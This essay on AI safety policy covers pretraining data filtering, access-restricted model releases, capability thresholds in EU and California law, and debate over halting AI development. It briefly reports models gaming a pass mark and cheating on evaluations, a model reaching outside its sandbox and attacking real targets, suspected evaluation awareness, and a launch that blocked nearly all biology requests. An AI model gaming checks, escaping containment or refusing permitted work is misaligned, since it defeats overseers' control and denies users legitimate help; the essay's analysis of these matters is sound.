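In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). Before training, a program searched every document for terms linked to dual-use biology and flagged the roughly 8% that contained at least two of them. The stricter filter discarded all the flagged documents. The milder one used a small language model to check the flagged documents meant for the final stage of training and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

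The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests unrelated to biology. Measuring what they had not learned took more care, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, they scored each answer separately so that a model could not compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

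The ignorance was also much more durable than unlearning. It survived further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about the missing subjects, more than ten times what the best earlier safeguards could withstand. But 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that it is not very much in absolute terms.

Supplying the missing information in the prompt removed most of the benefit of filtering. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract, since they could still read and reason. This weakness matters more as models learn to search the web. However, people who can find the right document with a search engine gain less from having a model read it for them. A company could also use this weakness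 by giving a filtered model access to the missing material only when an approved user is asking.

Anthropic's own experiment was less striking. Chen, Tucker and colleagues removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data and reported a 33% relative reduction in harmful knowledge (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost a third of its 8.7-point advantage over chance. Most ordinary skills showed no loss, though the results for mathematics were noisy.

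It is hard to tell how much companies rely on filtering. OpenAI has said it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of the data for an openly released model. But Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the big developers "don't really tell you anything" about such work.

### Does filtering work on larger models?

So far, larger models have not filled in the missing knowledge by themselves, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models has grown with size. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. On medical text, their largest filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When they removed whole documents, the figure was about 1/30.

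In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. They left viral proteins out of the training data. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered ones improved almost as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in other proteins, but only 36% as much for viral proteins.

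That 36% is also a reason for caution, because the filtered models still got better at the subject they were supposed not to know, even as they fell further behind the unfiltered ones. If danger begins at some fixed level of ability, a large enough filtered model might still reach it, though later than an unfiltered one. The safeguard also wasn't durable, since reversing it in the largest model cost about $80 of computing time, given access to the relevant data.

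In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) strengthened filtering by also pushing a model away from the unwanted subject, again medicine, at regular intervals during training. In a model of about a billion parameters, undoing this took 20 times as much further training as undoing filtering alone, but still only about 1/10,000 of the original training. The model also lost some knowledge of biology, though far less than it lost of medicine.

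In some subjects, harmful and useful knowledge may be too entangled for any of these methods to work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of computer security, where attackers and defenders share so many skills that removing one set may remove the other. The good regulator theorem and its later corrected versions suggest a more general drawback. If broad competence requires a good model of the world, a system with gaps in its model will be unreliable at tasks that depend on the missing knowledge, including some medical and protective ones.

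Limiting what a system knows also creates a political risk. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that a method for leaving out weapons research can also leave out historical events or unwelcome opinions.

### Facts and tendencies

Filtering training data has worked less well for preventing bad behaviour than for limiting factual knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which developers removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models trained on unfiltered data.

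One suggested explanation is that precise facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A tendency to be rude or to go along with harmful requests doesn't require precise knowledge and can arise from almost anything people write. A model may also have to recognise bad behaviour in order to avoid it. This is speculation, but it fits both sets of results.

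Chen and colleagues are more hopeful. They propose filtering out research papers that describe how an AI system might deceive its developers or game its rewards. This could leave a model less able to do these things and perhaps less inclined to. The first effect seems more likely than the second, since the larger gpt-oss model changed the pass mark without being taught to.

Withholding knowledge from a model is therefore mainly a defence against misuse. It can prevent the model from giving a murderer expert help, but a model that pursues its task regardless of the consequences can do harm with only ordinary competence.

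### Restricting access instead

A developer can also leave the knowledge in a model and limit who can use that knowledge. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 is available to everyone, and smaller AI systems called *classifiers* monitor its conversations. When they detect an attempt to copy the model's abilities, or a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry that they are meant to block, a less capable model answers instead. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some of these safeguards lifted, and it was at first available only to a small group of organisations that defend computers and infrastructure.

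Anthropic reported that the safeguards affected fewer than 5% of Fable 5's sessions on average, and acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests. Constellation Research's *Fable 5 and the Shift From Model Capability to Capability Governance* points out that such an average does not show who is affected. If professional biologists accounted for 2% of sessions, and the safeguards interrupted all of theirs and 1% of everyone else's, the overall rate would be about 3%, but biologists would effectively have no access to the new model.

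When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it blocked nearly all biology requests because it preferred an overcautious release to a delayed one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) announced an update that cut these interruptions by about 85%. People could now get help with laboratory results and symptoms, but the model still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

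Good and bad research can look alike. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A classifier given only a question about the venom cannot determine the questioner's intent. Anthropic therefore checks the person as well as the question, through programmes that give verified researchers wider access.

The safeguard against misuse also made it harder for outsiders to check the developer's claims. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because they could not readily tell which model had produced an answer. On one programming benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

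Restricting access to a model has one great advantage over filtering it and releasing it openly, because the developer can change its decision later, whereas nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. When a way round the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 prompted the US government to impose export controls, Anthropic suspended both models. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that both had returned, with a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

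Researchers are trying to build access control into the model itself. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes models in which separate modules learned virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing a module left the model knowing about as little of that subject as if it had been filtered out of the training data. Developers could therefore train a model once, then give virologists a version with the virology module and the public a version without it. The method worked at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but it depends on sorting the training data by subject, so entangled skills are a problem for it too.

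*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) describes a version that takes fewer resources, in which the model keeps all its knowledge but learns to use the hazardous part only when the company's server adds a special marker. The hazardous knowledge is still in the model if this restriction fails.

All of these schemes depend on the people with full access being trustworthy and on the model doing what they ask. They offer little protection against the model's own behaviour. When Mythos 5 attacked real targets in the UK test, its safeguards against cyberattacks had been switched off for authorised testers.

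### Why safety rules use capability thresholds

Most developers use *capability thresholds* to decide when such restrictions are worth the trouble. A company names a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it, and strengthens its safeguards if the model has it or might have it. O'Brien and colleagues quote examples from 2025. Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

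The thresholds change as models improve. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic updated two, one for automating AI research and one for developing new biological and chemical weapons. It had aimed its biology safeguards mostly at novices trying to recreate known weapons. According to WDBO, an American radio station's news site, the company said it could no longer be sure this was enough, because its current models can assist with complex research.

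Legislators have used a cruder measure, the amount of computing used in training. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The model's developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Developers can challenge the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as subject to these duties.

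California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The causes it lists include a model evading its developer's control, so the law covers harm that comes from a model's goals, even though it selects models by the amount of computation used to train them.

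Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the models in *Deep Ignorance*, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens, each needed about 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. That is about 1/440 of the European threshold and 1/4,400 of California's. The best public evidence on filtering therefore comes from models far smaller than those that worry legislators most.

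The same arithmetic shows a gap in the laws. The amount of computing used to train a model is a rough guide to its general ability but a poor guide to the danger it poses in a specialised field. The largest protein model that Maiwald and colleagues trained took about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, yet specialised models of this kind raise some of the most serious concerns about misuse.

### Why ability is easier to test than goals

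Laws and company policies rely on capability partly because it is easier to measure than goals. A regulator can estimate how much computing power a model's training will use before it begins, but nobody can examine the goals of a model that does not yet exist. Tests of ability also have answers that testers can check. If a model solves a hard problem in 5% of attempts, 100 attempts have a more than 99% chance of including at least one success, and one genuine success is enough to show that the model can solve the problem.

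Evaluation awareness, a system's knowledge that it is being tested, is usually a much bigger problem when measuring goals than when measuring capability. An arithmetic exam still works when pupils know they are sitting one, but a test of honesty may not.

Tests of ability can still mislead. A low score may mean that the testers did not know how to get the best out of a model, or that the model held back on purpose. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes. Cheating can also distort scores, as it did in METR's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

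Even a perfect measure of ability would leave out part of the risk. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 would both count as highly capable in computer security, but the later model reached outside the weakened sandbox far less often. A rule based only on capability would treat them alike. This is a good reason for the European code of practice to cover propensities too, although assessments of them will be less certain than assessments of capability.

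### The case for a halt

Some people conclude that if goals are so hard to check, nobody should build much more capable systems at all. Yudkowsky and Soares made this case to a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument starts from goals:

1. Developers grow modern AI systems through training and do not design them piece by piece. They can read the billions of numbers inside a network but cannot tell from them what it will pursue.
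2. Training rewards behaviour, and many different aims produce the same behaviour during training. Evolution favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich sweet food, and their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and has practically no calories.
3. A far more capable system would find ways to satisfy its aims that its training never covered, and almost none of the best ways would leave room for people.
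4. Developers can learn from mistakes only while their systems are too weak to defeat them. The first failure of a superintelligent system would also be the last.

They propose limiting capability through an international treaty that would put every powerful AI chip under monitoring. They suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient ways of building AI. As a last resort, countries would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules.

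People can blame an AI's goals for the danger and still limit its capability, just as a town that cannot tell whether its dam is sound can still keep the water low. Yudkowsky and Soares think no known method reliably reduces the chance that a superintelligence attempts harm, so they focus on capability, which governments can control by counting chips. Capability is then a source of danger in the practical sense that it is the thing to change, even though the fault lies in the goals. A halt would also reduce the misuse that Nielsen fears, which alignment alone would not.

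### Replies to the case for a halt

The philosopher William MacAskill, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book in 2025, objected to its comparison of AI training with evolution, since developers can test and retrain their systems. He also thinks the book moves too quickly from claiming that a system's goals will be imperfect to claiming that it will want a world without people. The improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 supports him to some extent, because it shows that training can change what a model tends to do. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that such results come from systems too weak to take over, some of which suspected they were being tested.

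Much therefore depends on whether progress is sudden. If systems improve gradually, developers will see many small failures and can correct them before a fatal one occurs, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But if one generation is harmless and the next unstoppable, lessons from the first may not apply to the second. Anthropic faced a mild version of this problem with Mythos Preview, though that jump was far smaller than the one Yudkowsky and Soares envision.

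Other critics doubt that a halt could last. If researchers halved the computing power needed to train a given model every year, then after ten years a limit on computing power would have to be about 1,000 times lower to keep that model out of reach. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to restrict research as well as chips, but research is much easier to hide than a data centre. A country that suspected its rivals of cheating would have a strong reason to cheat too.

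Narayanan and Kapoor have another objection to such policies. Allowing only a few licensed bodies to build or hold powerful AI concentrates power in them, and one failure or theft can then affect everyone. They would rather spread defences widely. That approach is stronger against misuse of ordinary systems than against a machine that could overcome all the defences at once.

A halt would also delay any good the technology could do. Suppose a ten-year halt to more advanced AI would cut the chance that everyone dies from 20% to 10%. With eight billion people alive, this would save 800 million lives on average. If the technology would have prevented ten million deaths a year, the halt would lead to 100 million deaths and would clearly be worth it. But if the halt only cut the chance from 1% to 0.5%, it would save 40 million lives on average, less than half the number lost. Counting future generations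 would favour the halt in both cases, provided that it did not become permanent.

People who disagree only about the size of the risk can thus reach opposite conclusions about a halt, and no test of present models can settle how large the risk is. Thresholds are a compromise that lets development continue until a model shows a specified ability, then requires better evidence of safety before anyone goes further. This works only if the tests detect the ability in time and someone is prepared to stop when the evidence is missing.
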